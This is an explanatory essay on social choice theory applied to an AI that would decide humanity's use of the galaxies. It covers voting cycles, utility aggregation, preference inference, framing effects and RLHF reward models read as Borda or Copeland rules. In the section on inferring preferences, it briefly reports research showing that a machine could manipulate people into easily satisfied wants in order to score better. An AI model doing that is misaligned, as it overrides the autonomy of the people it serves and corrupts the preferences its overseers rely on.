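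Majority preferences can be disorderly even when every voter's own preferences are consistent. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that for any list of options, however one arbitrarily chooses which option in each pair the majority should prefer, some population of consistent voters has exactly those majority preferences.

The construction in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) adds two voters for each pair of options. Suppose there are four options and A should beat B. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other ranks them D, C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Doing the same for every pair produces the whole pattern of majority preferences, and adding more copies of the two voters for a pair makes that pair's majority larger.

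Producing any given pattern takes at most n(n − 1) voters for n options. Eight billion people are enough to produce any pattern on more than 80,000 options, if the remaining people come in pairs with opposite rankings. Far fewer voters are usually enough. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), a proof from 1959 cut the limit to n + 2, so 100 options need at most 102 voters instead of 9,900. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, found that five voters can produce every pattern on up to twelve options, but not every pattern on 22.

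A planner who knows that each person's preferences are consistent therefore can't infer whether the majority preferences are consistent too. The majority preferences could look as if someone had tossed a coin for each pair of options. But McGarvey chose his voters to fit the pattern, and a real population might be much easier to plan for.

### Opinions that fall along a line

Suppose 40% of people want to stay in the solar system, 25% want to settle only the Milky Way, and 35% want to settle every galaxy within reach. If those who want every galaxy prefer settling the Milky Way to staying in the solar system, the Milky Way beats the solar system by 60% to 40%. If those who want to stay in the solar system prefer settling only the Milky Way to settling every galaxy, the Milky Way also beats every galaxy, by 65% to 35%.

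Preferences like these are *single-peaked*, which means the options can be arranged along one line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting on single-peaked preferences always gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the middle voter on the line. With an even number of voters, ties can still make the ranking inconsistent.

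The preferences of the three groups that disagreed about the preserve, planets and machines do not fit this pattern. When three options are arranged on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But each of these options is some group's last choice, so no arrangement makes all three groups' preferences single-peaked, as Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

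Arrow's result doesn't apply to single-peaked preferences, because the rule for combining them no longer has to work for every population. But an arbitrary population's preferences may not be single-peaked. Someone might rank the middle option, settling only the Milky Way, below both staying at home and settling every galaxy, because she thinks it would bring most of the dangers of expansion and few of the benefits. Plans also differ in more than one way, such as who lives in the galaxies and how they treat digital minds, and people may not be able to arrange them all along one line.

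Voting on how to divide resources produces cycles even among people with very simple wishes. Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah vote on how to divide some galaxies, and each wants only a larger share. Dana and Eli could take half each and leave Farah with nothing. Farah could then offer Eli two-thirds and keep a third, and both of them would vote for it. Dana, who now has nothing, could offer Farah two-thirds and keep a third herself. Eli could then offer Dana an even split, which would bring back the first division. A population that chose to divide the galaxies instead of agreeing on a plan could keep voting to replace one division with another.

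### How often cycles happen

The political scientist William Riker thought that results like Arrow's undermined the idea of government by the will of the people. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* that Riker's historical examples of cycles were mistaken and that real cycles are rare. Several other researchers have also argued that cycles are rare, but List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) noted in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that the field as a whole had not accepted this.

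Calculations that make majority cycles look common often assume that every possible ranking is equally popular. Under that assumption, a very large population choosing among three options would have a cycle about 9% of the time, and the chance rises with the number of options. Real opinions are seldom spread so evenly, and in a large population even a slight lean towards some rankings is usually enough to prevent a cycle.

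This is good evidence about elections, where people choose from a few familiar options, but weaker evidence about plans for the galaxies, because a planner could propose a huge number of futures and most people have never thought about any of them.

Discussion might make cycles less likely. List and colleagues tested this with nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer questions, read a balanced briefing, spend a weekend discussing the subject and questioning experts, and then answer again. Participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, such as how to meet electricity needs in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic.

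For each issue, the researchers found the line on which the most participants had single-peaked preferences and recorded the share who did. With three options and no ties, this share can't fall below two-thirds, because any line fits four of the six possible rankings, but with five options it can fall to 2/15.

| How much attention the issue had already received | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
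|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| A lot | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The share rose by an average of 0.101 across all thirteen issues. The increase was larger among participants who finished with more knowledge of the subject (0.147) than among those who finished with less (0.052). This suggests that people were learning about the options and not merely copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

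Participants seem to have come closer to agreeing on what the choice was about, even though agreement about the best option rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average. For example, people who learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind power is clean and expensive, and natural gas is in between can place all three on the same line from cheapest to cleanest, even if they disagree about which is best.

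Most people have hardly discussed what to do with the galaxies, so discussion might do a lot to bring their preferences into line with a shared ordering. But even after a weekend of discussion, more than a third of participants on the least-discussed issues still had preferences that did not fit the best ordering. It is also unclear how to order a nature preserve, inhabited planets and happiness machines. Environmentalists might order them by how much they disturb nature, while utilitarians might order them by how much happiness they contain. To agree on one ordering, the two groups would have to settle part of their disagreement.

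### Adding up how much people want things

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. The first group in the majority cycle might find the preserve only slightly better than the planets but hate the machines. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi takes the strength of preferences into account.

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences are coherent enough to express as a *utility*, which is a number for each outcome such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average. He assumed the same of the collective. If everyone also agrees on the probabilities and the collective respects unanimous preferences, then the collective's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

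U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the weight she gets, and so on for all n people. A sum like this can't produce a cycle, because it gives every option a single number. For example, the three groups could have these utilities:

| | Preserve | Planets | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Third group | 6 | 0 | 10 |
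| Total with equal weights | 16 | 19 | 15 |

Each group's ranking is the same as before, but the planets now win, followed by the preserve and the machines.

Utilities have no natural unit, so doubling all the third group's numbers describes exactly the same preferences, including its preferences among gambles. But the totals become 22 for the preserve, 19 for the planets and 25 for the machines, so the machines win. Someone has to decide how much one person's strong preference counts against another's, and neither person's choices can settle this. Arrow thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense.

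A planner could put everyone on the same scale, with 10 for each person's best option and 0 for the worst, as in the table. But suppose somebody proposes a fourth option that only the third group finds horrifying. The third group would score that option 0, and its scores for the original three would move closer together. Its preferences among those three would then count for less, although nobody's feelings about them had changed.

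Refusing to compare people has strange results too. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor. Paul wants some of Peter's money, and Peter wants to keep it. They would have the same preferences if Peter were poor and Paul were rich, since each wants more for himself. A rule based only on how each person ranks the options would therefore have to treat taking from the rich to give to the poor the same as taking from the poor to give to the rich.

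Harsanyi's theorem also requires every individual to have coherent preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no numbers assigned to the three options can match those preferences. Korinek and Balwit point out that a utility function also requires people to be able to compare all the options, which someone who has never thought about galaxies may be unable to do. They add that even some consistent preferences can't be represented by a utility function. An environmentalist might care first about how much wilderness survives and consider happiness only to break ties. If wilderness and happiness can both vary continuously, no way of assigning each outcome a single number can represent her preferences.

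### Working out what an inconsistent person wants

A planner could try to repair each person's preferences before combining them, by watching what people do, working out what they really want, and treating behaviour that doesn't fit as mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone does not contain enough information to do this.

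They divide a person into her wants and the decision process that turns them into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Even if he knew what she would do in every possible situation, he could not tell which part of her behaviour came from her wants and which from bad decisions, because any set of wants could produce the same behaviour when paired with some decision process.

The candidate paid the dean $60 and ended up with the contract he started with, and four explanations fit everything he did. The natural one is that he wanted a good job and more money but compared the contracts badly. He might also have wanted to make exactly those swaps and been perfectly rational. Or he might have wanted to avoid them but had a decision process that always picked the worst action by his own standards. Or he might have wanted nothing at all and swapped contracts by reflex.

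When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. This does not rule out the silly explanations, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself and so are about as short as any explanation can be.

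A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, since it must include the size of each of a person's biases. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The authors argue that sensible explanations are longer but do not prove it. They do prove that reversing both a person's wants and her decision process makes an explanation only slightly longer. A planner therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a galaxy full of life or is trying to prevent one and failing. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because a strange enough language could make any chosen explanation short.

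Their poker example makes the same point with a less absurd pair of explanations. Alice has a strong hand against Bob and calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, although they attribute opposite wants to her.

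An observer can get an answer by making further assumptions. The strongest is that people always choose what they want most, which rules out mistakes and would imply that the candidate wanted to lose $60. A weaker assumption is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This works badly when people make the same mistake every time, because the mistake then looks like a preference. Researchers have also modeled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred them together with preferences.

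Looking at how a person decides may also help. If Alice is calculating the odds from the cards, she presumably wants the money, though an observer needs to know what the steps in her reasoning mean. Finally, people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, and an AI could start from those judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", because they define what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake and can't be learned just by watching people.

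Asking people what they want still requires someone to decide which answers to believe, because answers are also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values. They also mention an experiment on choices between gambles, where some participants changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument.

It is still worth trying to understand people despite this result. Nobody seriously thinks the candidate wanted to lose money, and shared assumptions like this work well enough for contracts and poker. They help less in deciding what to do with the galaxies, because people disagree about what a sensible person would want there. If someone says she wants every galaxy left empty, a planner must decide whether she deeply values this or has failed to imagine the alternatives, and her behaviour on Earth may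 be consistent with either.

A bad assumption could also lead a planner to change people instead of serving them. Advertisers can manipulate people into buying a product and then conclude that those people like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine could make the same error on purpose. If it assigns even a small probability to manipulated people truly wanting whatever they now pursue, it may score better by giving them wants that are very easy to satisfy.

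### Agreeing for opposite reasons

People with coherent preferences can also agree to something only because at least one of them has the facts wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a project to build colonies of digital minds, and nobody knows whether the minds would be conscious. Ann wants conscious minds to enjoy the galaxy, so she values the project at +1 if they are conscious and −1 if they aren't. Ben wants useful machines that can't suffer, so he assigns the opposite values. Ann is 90% sure the minds would be conscious, Ben is 90% sure they wouldn't be, and each would also have to give up 0.2 for the project.

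Ann and Ben each expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.2 = 0.6, so both approve. But if the colonies are conscious, Ann ends up with +0.8 and Ben with −1.2. If they are not, the results are reversed. The total is −0.4 either way.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler compared it to a duel that both men accept because each is sure he will win. Korinek and Balwit propose that an AI act only on preferences that nearly everyone shares. In a population made up entirely of people like Ann and Ben, such an AI would find no objection to the project.

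In this example, Ann and Ben agree on the project only because their beliefs differ. Their values conflict whatever the facts are, so if both learned the truth, one of them would oppose it. One can therefore dispute the Pareto condition here without ignoring what they value, although Arrow thought that only someone who wanted to deny people whatever they wished for could dispute it.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that the collective should follow unanimous preferences only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. Under their conditions, the collective's beliefs are a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, and its utility is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. With equal weights, the collective would assign a 50% probability to the colonies being conscious. At that probability, the project's expected utility is −0.2 for both Ann and Ben, so the collective would reject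 it.

Averaging people's beliefs works poorly if some people know much more than others. If Ann has studied digital minds for years and Ben has guessed, giving their beliefs equal weight wastes what she knows. But giving her more weight requires somebody to decide that she is the expert. Most people also have little evidence about what distant colonies would be like, and no method of averaging would remove an error that nearly everyone shares.

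### Giving more weight to better predictions

Without the cost, Ann and Ben's project would be just a bet on whether the colonies are conscious. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that when people with different beliefs share one AI, every efficient arrangement includes bets like this. An arrangement is efficient if no other arrangement would give one person more, by her own beliefs, without giving someone else less by theirs.

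In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

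Harsanyi's fixed weights can't produce this arrangement, because under them the colour wouldn't affect the robot's choice. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient AI must instead multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person's beliefs gave to what the AI has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. If five independent observations with the same odds all favoured Alice's beliefs, her weight would be 59,049 times his. If people have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and the rule is the same as Harsanyi's.

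The shift gives people who disagree about the facts a reason to share an AI, since each expects to gain from being right. It may also make them less likely to race to build separate AIs, and reducing that risk was Critch's main motive for the work. But the cake bet is a case of spurious unanimity. It lowers the total value whatever the colour, because an even split is worth 40 and giving the whole cake to either person is worth only 30.

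Over a long enough period, an AI that followed this rule could end up serving almost only the people whose beliefs had predicted events best. Those people might be wise, but a well-informed sadist would gain influence in the same way. People who began with confident but mistaken beliefs would lose nearly all their influence, even though they had agreed to the rule.

Critch and Russell assume that everyone knows what the others believe and still disagrees after taking that into account. This limits the result, because someone who learned that billions of people disagreed with her might become much less sure of her beliefs, and the weights would then shift more slowly. The weights also change only in response to what the AI can observe. If nothing could ever reveal whether the colonies were conscious, Ann and Ben's disagreement would never change their weights, and both could go on paying for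 the project.

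## How much the way of asking decides the answer

An aggregation rule is only one part of the control interface, and changing any part can change the result even if nobody changes her mind.

Suppose 100 people must choose what to do with the distant galaxies. They can leave them untouched forever, reserve them so later generations can decide, or settle them now.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
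|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | leave untouched | reserve | settle |
| 35 | settle | reserve | leave untouched |
| 25 | reserve | settle | leave untouched |

If each person votes for one option and the one with the most votes wins (plurality voting), leaving the galaxies untouched wins with 40 votes. In a two-round runoff, reserving comes last in the first round and drops out. Its 25 supporters switch to settling, which wins by 60 to 40. If people compare the options two at a time, reserving wins, because it beats leaving the galaxies untouched by 60 to 40 and settling by 65 to 35.

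All of these rules are in real use. British parliamentary elections use plurality, French presidential elections use a runoff, and the Debian software project elects its leader by pairwise comparisons. The voters' preferences are also coherent. They are single-peaked, since reserving lies between the other two options and nobody ranks it last, so there is no majority cycle.

The best case for reserving is that no majority prefers any other option to it. Sixty people rank leaving the galaxies untouched last, and 40 rank settling them last. But only 25 people rank reserving first, and someone who thinks a plan for the cosmos needs committed supporters could reasonably prefer a runoff. We can't tell from the votes whether broad acceptance matters more than strong support.

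Voters who know the rule may also vote dishonestly. If eight of the 40 who want the galaxies untouched vote for reserving in the first round of the runoff, reserving gets 33 votes and leaving them untouched gets 32. Reserving then reaches the second round and beats settling, so those eight get their second choice instead of their last. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three options can win and chance plays no part, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying under every rule except dictatorship.

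These three rules would all pick the same option if 51 people ranked it first. They can pick different options when opinion is more divided, which seems likely if people can choose among a huge number of futures.

### The order of the votes

If voters are honest and one option beats every other, as reserving does here, the order of the votes doesn't change the result. But in the majority cycle over the nature preserve, inhabited planets and happiness machines, the option introduced last always wins. A chair who wants the machines can hold the first vote between the preserve and the planets. The preserve wins that vote, then loses to the machines.

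A chair who can write new proposals has even more power. Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah are voting on what percentage of the galaxies to settle and what percentage of the settlers should be digital minds. Dana's ideal is 40% and 40%, Eli's is 60% and 40%, and Farah's is 40% and 60%. Each prefers whichever plan is closer to their ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a graph with the two percentages as its axes. The chair makes four proposals in turn, and each beats the one before it by two votes to one.

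| Plan (settled, digital) | Distance from Dana's ideal | From Eli's | From Farah's | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45% | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | (starting plan) |
| 54%, 54% | 19.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | Eli and Farah |
| 54%, 27% | 19.1 | 14.3 | 35.8 | Dana and Eli |
| 27%, 27% | 18.4 | 35.5 | 35.5 | Dana and Farah |
| 72%, 72% | 45.3 | 34.2 | 34.2 | Eli and Farah |

All three would rather have kept the starting plan than end up with the last one.

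Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chair can lead voters from any plan to any other by a series of majority votes if the voters prefer plans closer to their ideal, the plans differ along at least two dimensions, and no plan beats or ties with every other. A plan that beats or ties with every other exists only in special cases, such as when the voters' ideals are balanced around one point. Norman Schofield proved a related result in 1978 for a much wider class of smooth preferences, though it needs more dimensions to hold in general.

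These results describe what a chair could do, provided that she is free to propose anything and stop whenever she likes, and that the voters judge each pair of plans honestly, without thinking about what comes next. If Eli and Farah had foreseen the last plan, they would have rejected the first change.

Real legislatures usually seem far more stable than this. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued around 1980 that legislative procedures are often the reason. If Dana, Eli and Farah must vote on each percentage separately, the middle position wins both times, and the result is 40% and 40%. Eli and Farah would both prefer 50% and 50%, but they can't propose it because it changes two things at once. Legislatures do something similar when they send different subjects to different committees.

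Requiring a larger majority can also prevent cycles. In 1988 Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved that a majority of about 64% rules them out if opinions are spread in a suitably smooth way around a centre. But a high threshold protects whatever plan is already in place, and someone had to choose that plan. Each of these rules creates stability by limiting what voters can propose or how easily they can change the plan, so the people who design the limits gain some of the influence that the chair loses.

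### The wording of the question

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. About 72% of participants chose the certain programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

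The Many Labs project repeated this experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and reported in 2014 that the effect was real but about half as large as in the original. David Mandel has suggested that some participants read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". In his experiments the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200", though other researchers still found it after making the wording precise.

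A planner could describe the same plan for the galaxies as saving a third of them for nature or as giving up two-thirds of them to settlers. Few people have a firm enough view to resist being swayed by the description.

The kind of answer people give matters too. Consider two bets:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

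Two bets, one safer and one riskier, are each worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet when they can have only one, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when they value the two separately. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this *preference reversal* in 1971. In their first experiment, 73% of the 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

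The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the finding didn't apply to economics. They paid people according to their decisions, but the reversals still occurred in about 70% of cases where someone had chosen the safer bet. A planner who asked people to choose between two futures could therefore get the opposite ranking from one who asked the same people how much each future was worth.

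Asking people how much they value something also tells a planner little about how much its scale matters to them. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Defenders of such surveys reply that better ones usually find people willing to pay more for larger benefits. Even so, someone who would pay $80 to protect one galaxy might well offer a similar amount to protect a billion, and it would be rash to conclude that she places almost no value on the rest.

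People may also answer a different question from the one the planner meant. Forethought points out that a procedure designed to give everyone what they want can produce very different results from one that combines everyone's best guesses about what is right. Someone might want a galaxy for her descendants but think it right to leave it for others. If she votes mainly to show which side she is on, her vote may not reveal what she wants or what she thinks is right.

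A person can give different answers to the same question even when the wording stays the same. Boerstler and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over about two weeks, with only the order changing. They changed their answers on the controversial cases around 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision hard or took longer over it.

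Random changes in people's answers do limited damage in a large vote. Suppose 60% of people favour settling the galaxies, and everybody has a 15% chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer. The expected vote for settling is 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 57%, which is still a majority. Wording can do more damage because it can push most people in the same direction. Random changes matter more to a planner who builds a detailed model of one person from a single interview.

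### How little each person can say

If each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach can have one of three uses, just naming a favourite plan takes about 32 billion yes-or-no answers. A person answering one every second without sleeping would need about a thousand years.

Most of those plans differ in ways nobody would care about, so a planner could describe each plan by a few important features. But the number of plans still grows very fast as features are added, and forty yes-or-no features allow about 1.1 trillion plans. A person can name her favourite with forty answers, but ranking all the plans would take about 42 trillion answers.

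In *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, Hoang (2020) raises the same difficulty for software that moderates hate speech. If the software has *d* adjustable settings, people would have to choose among roughly 2ᵈ versions. Collecting only *d* yes-or-no answers from each voter makes the task manageable but will generally lead to a worse choice than full information would. Hoang adds that calculations of the worst possible loss may be too pessimistic, because they leave out reasonable assumptions about people's preferences and how similar they are.

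If people take the shortcut of voting on each feature separately, they can end up with the result they all fear most. Suppose they are deciding which of three freedoms to give future settlers: to create digital minds, to make their own laws, and to keep out inspectors. Everyone wants to grant exactly two and most fears granting all three, because settlers with all three could torture digital minds in secret. But a third of people would withhold the freedom to create digital minds, a third the freedom to make laws, and a third the freedom to keep out inspectors. Each freedom passes by two to one, so the settlers get all three.

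Voting one decision at a time has the important advantage that a suitable version gives nobody a reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a version that counts only which way people lean on each decision, so they can't gain by exaggerating how much they care. The proof assumes that the benefits of separate decisions add up, whereas the danger of the three freedoms comes from combining them. A planner could treat the combination as a separate feature, but people would then have to compare whole packages again.

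Another shortcut is to ask each person a few questions, build a model of her preferences, and let the model vote for her on everything else. Hoang describes tests of this idea, called *virtual democracy*, on self-driving cars, kidney donation and food donation. Researchers can save effort by choosing each question based on earlier answers. But *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that how well this works depends on what researchers assume about the form of people's preferences and how much people's answers vary. If someone has answered forty questions and her model votes on a trillion plans, those assumptions largely determine its votes.

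### Training AI systems from human ratings

Companies already combine the preferences of many people when they train chatbots. In the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and say which is better. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

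Developers often treat disagreement between raters as random error around one correct judgement. If the raters actually want different things, training also acts as a rule for combining their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work on which rule it is. In an idealised version with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the usual training method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would.

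When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted rate of winning against a randomly drawn rival equals its actual rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the scores rank the answers by how often they win. The Borda count also ranks options by their wins, since an option gets one point each time a voter prefers it to a rival.

This rule gives 125 points to reserving the galaxies, 95 to settling them and 80 to leaving them untouched when applied to the 100 voters. But suppose somebody adds a fourth option, settling them in slightly slower ships, and everyone ranks it just below ordinary settling. Ordinary settling now beats reserving by 195 points to 190 because an inferior version of it was added.

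Chatbots can easily produce near-copies of an answer by phrasing it in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an answer less weight when many others are close to it. Someone then has to decide which answers count as close. An environmentalist may see a galaxy settled by humans and one settled by digital minds as two versions of the same outcome, but to someone who cares about digital minds they are very different.

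Developers often reduce the ratings of each pair to the majority's choice before training. In the idealised case, this changes the rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many other options they beat in head-to-head majority votes. Reserving then wins with or without the slower ships, but a majority of 51% now affects training the same way as one of 99%.

A reward model can also contradict a preference that everybody shares. Suppose everyone would prefer settling 10% of the galaxies to settling none, and settling none to settling them all. A very simple reward model scores each plan by multiplying the share settled by a single number. Settling every galaxy differs far more from the other two plans than they differ from each other, so the best fit makes that number negative. The model then scores settling none above settling 10%, the opposite of what everyone prefers.

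Real reward models are much more flexible than this, but they have to score answers that nobody has rated, so they can't set each score independently. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that for a large family of training methods with linear reward models, there is some population whose unanimous preference the trained model reverses. Later work extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in deployed systems.

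Comparisons between two answers, like rankings, leave out how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues study how much value this can lose, assuming each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each rater. Their parameter η measures how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. They report that for large η, the best answer can be worth at least about η times as much as the one that wins by the Borda count. No rule that sees only one comparison from each rater can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

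The result implies that consistent raters can be less informative than inconsistent ones. Raters who never make mistakes will choose the answer they prefer whether the preference is weak or strong. Unreliable raters change their minds more often when the preference is weak, so their inconsistency helps show how strong it is. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal enough about how preferences are distributed for a planner to take their strength into account.

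The last stage of training can magnify an error in the scores. In the standard formula, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative odds by *e* raised to the power of 0.1β, where β is a number the developers choose. That factor is about 2.7 if β is 10 and about 148 if β is 50. The chatbot can then give one answer almost every time, even if the raters only slightly preferred it.

Other methods choose partly by chance. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery would beat it, on average, in a majority vote. With the 100 voters, it would always choose reserving, but if the preserve, planets and machines form a cycle with equal majorities, each gets a one-third chance. Its guarantee is close to η/2, the best possible. If people would accept a division, a planner might prefer to treat the probabilities as shares and give each use a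 third of the galaxies.

A simpler lottery picks one voter at random and does what she wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it gives nobody a reason to lie. It would be a fair way to make thousands of small decisions, but for one permanent decision by the 100 voters, it has a 75% chance of choosing an outcome that at least 40 of them like least. The same paper shows how to train a system to maximize total benefit while limiting how much anyone may lose, though people would have to choose the limit.

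### Bargaining early or late

When people make a decision can matter as much as the rule they use to make it. According to Forethought, people who bargain now might get most of what they want from ordinary goods such as health and comfort. Once they are rich, they will already have those goods and may care much more about getting more galaxies.

Suppose Gita and Hugo are dividing 100 galaxies. Gita is poor, and the first galaxy would give her security and a long life, which she values at 1,000. She values each further galaxy at 1. Hugo is comfortable and values every galaxy at 1. Economists often predict or recommend the bargain John Nash proposed, which maximizes the product of the two people's gains. If neither gets anything without a deal, Gita takes one galaxy and Hugo takes 99, because 1,000 × 99 is larger than the product for any other division.

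If they wait to bargain until Gita has become comfortable without the deal, each galaxy is worth 1 to both of them, and they take 50 each. Gita's tastes and the rule are the same in both cases. In the early bargain, each gets more than 90% of the value they could have had, by their own standards at the time. But once Gita is rich, she may regret having given up 49 galaxies for something she would soon have had anyway.

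What happens without a deal matters just as much. Suppose both are comfortable, but Hugo has faster ships and could seize 60 galaxies if talks failed. Nash's rule gives him those 60 and splits the other 40 equally, so he ends up with 80 without having to launch a ship.

Requiring everyone's consent makes the fallback even more powerful. If the 100 voters must agree unanimously, whichever option is the fallback wins, because the people who like it best can refuse every other proposal. This happens even though all the voters seem to have the same veto.

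### Letting people choose the procedure

One reply is that the population should choose how it is asked. Yudkowsky planned for this by allowing people's extrapolated volition to replace the procedure that the programmers had started with. But he also wrote that one can't start from nothing, because asking humanity which procedure it wants already requires a procedure that works well enough to answer very complicated questions.

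He admitted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each stable and the best by its own standards. They might also all lead to roughly the same place, and he didn't claim to know which would happen. He suggested that the AI could survey the possible starting points and endpoints to see whether one clearly stood out. If several remained, he would accept any of them as long as the result was a good place to live.

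The 100 voters show how several endpoints could be stable. Suppose they know what each rule would produce and vote on which rule to use. Everyone ranks the rules by their results, so the 40 who want the galaxies untouched prefer plurality, the 35 who want to settle them prefer the runoff, and the 25 who want to reserve them prefer pairwise comparisons. A plurality vote on the rules therefore selects plurality, a runoff selects the runoff, and pairwise comparisons select pairwise comparisons. The same happens if they vote on how to choose the rule, however many times they repeat the step. Whoever sets the first rule decides what happens to the galaxies, even though the population votes to approve that rule.

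Yudkowsky accepted that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," but some of this influence did not worry him. He pointed out that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could also change the future of humanity. A programmer who wants to rule the world cannot use influence that nobody can predict. But a programmer who had seen an opinion poll of the 100 voters could predict exactly what each rule would do.

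People might agree more easily on a rule if they didn't know whom it would favour. A country can adopt a voting system that its citizens expect to use for many elections, because few of them can tell whom it will favour in fifty years. This is a good reason to settle the procedure early, before anyone has asked the population how the galaxies should be used. Settling it early helps less if there will be only one major decision and some people already know what they want from it.

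Somebody had to write each country's constitution without constitutional authority, and countries live with the result partly because they can amend it. A population could likewise start with an imperfect interface, then improve it and correct earlier mistakes, provided that its early decisions were reversible. The starting rule would still influence which amendments passed, as the 100 voters' choice of rules shows.

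A planner could also ask the population in many different ways and make permanent changes only when the answers agreed. That would protect people from wording or an order of votes chosen to produce a particular result. If every reasonable procedure rejected filling the galaxies with paperclips, it would hardly matter which one the planner had started with. But the 100 voters would give three different answers under different procedures, so the planner would have to wait and leave the decision to later generations, which is what the 25 who wanted to reserve the galaxies had asked for. Waiting may still be the wisest choice, since it keeps the other two options open and nobody ranks it last, but the other 75 voters would have good reason to deny that it was neutral.

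## Whether people who learn and deliberate still want what they first said

Leaving the galaxies to later generations makes most sense if people who know more would choose differently. Researchers have tested this by comparing what people first say about prisons, refugees, elections and gambles with what they say after learning or thinking more, though nobody has tested it with choices about galaxies.

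### Estimating what an informed public would think

One method uses only an ordinary survey. Researchers compare people who know a lot about a subject with people of similar age, income and background who know little. They assume that the second group would answer like the first if they learned more.

Suppose half a population are teachers and half are farmers, and a fifth of each group knows a lot about space. These are the shares who favour settling the galaxies:

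| | Those who know a lot | Those who know little | Whole group now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 70% | 50% | 54% |
| Farmers | 30% | 45% | 42% |

About 48% of the population now favours settlement. If everyone knew a lot, the total would rise only to 50%, but support would rise by 16 points to 70% among teachers and fall by 12 points to 30% among farmers.

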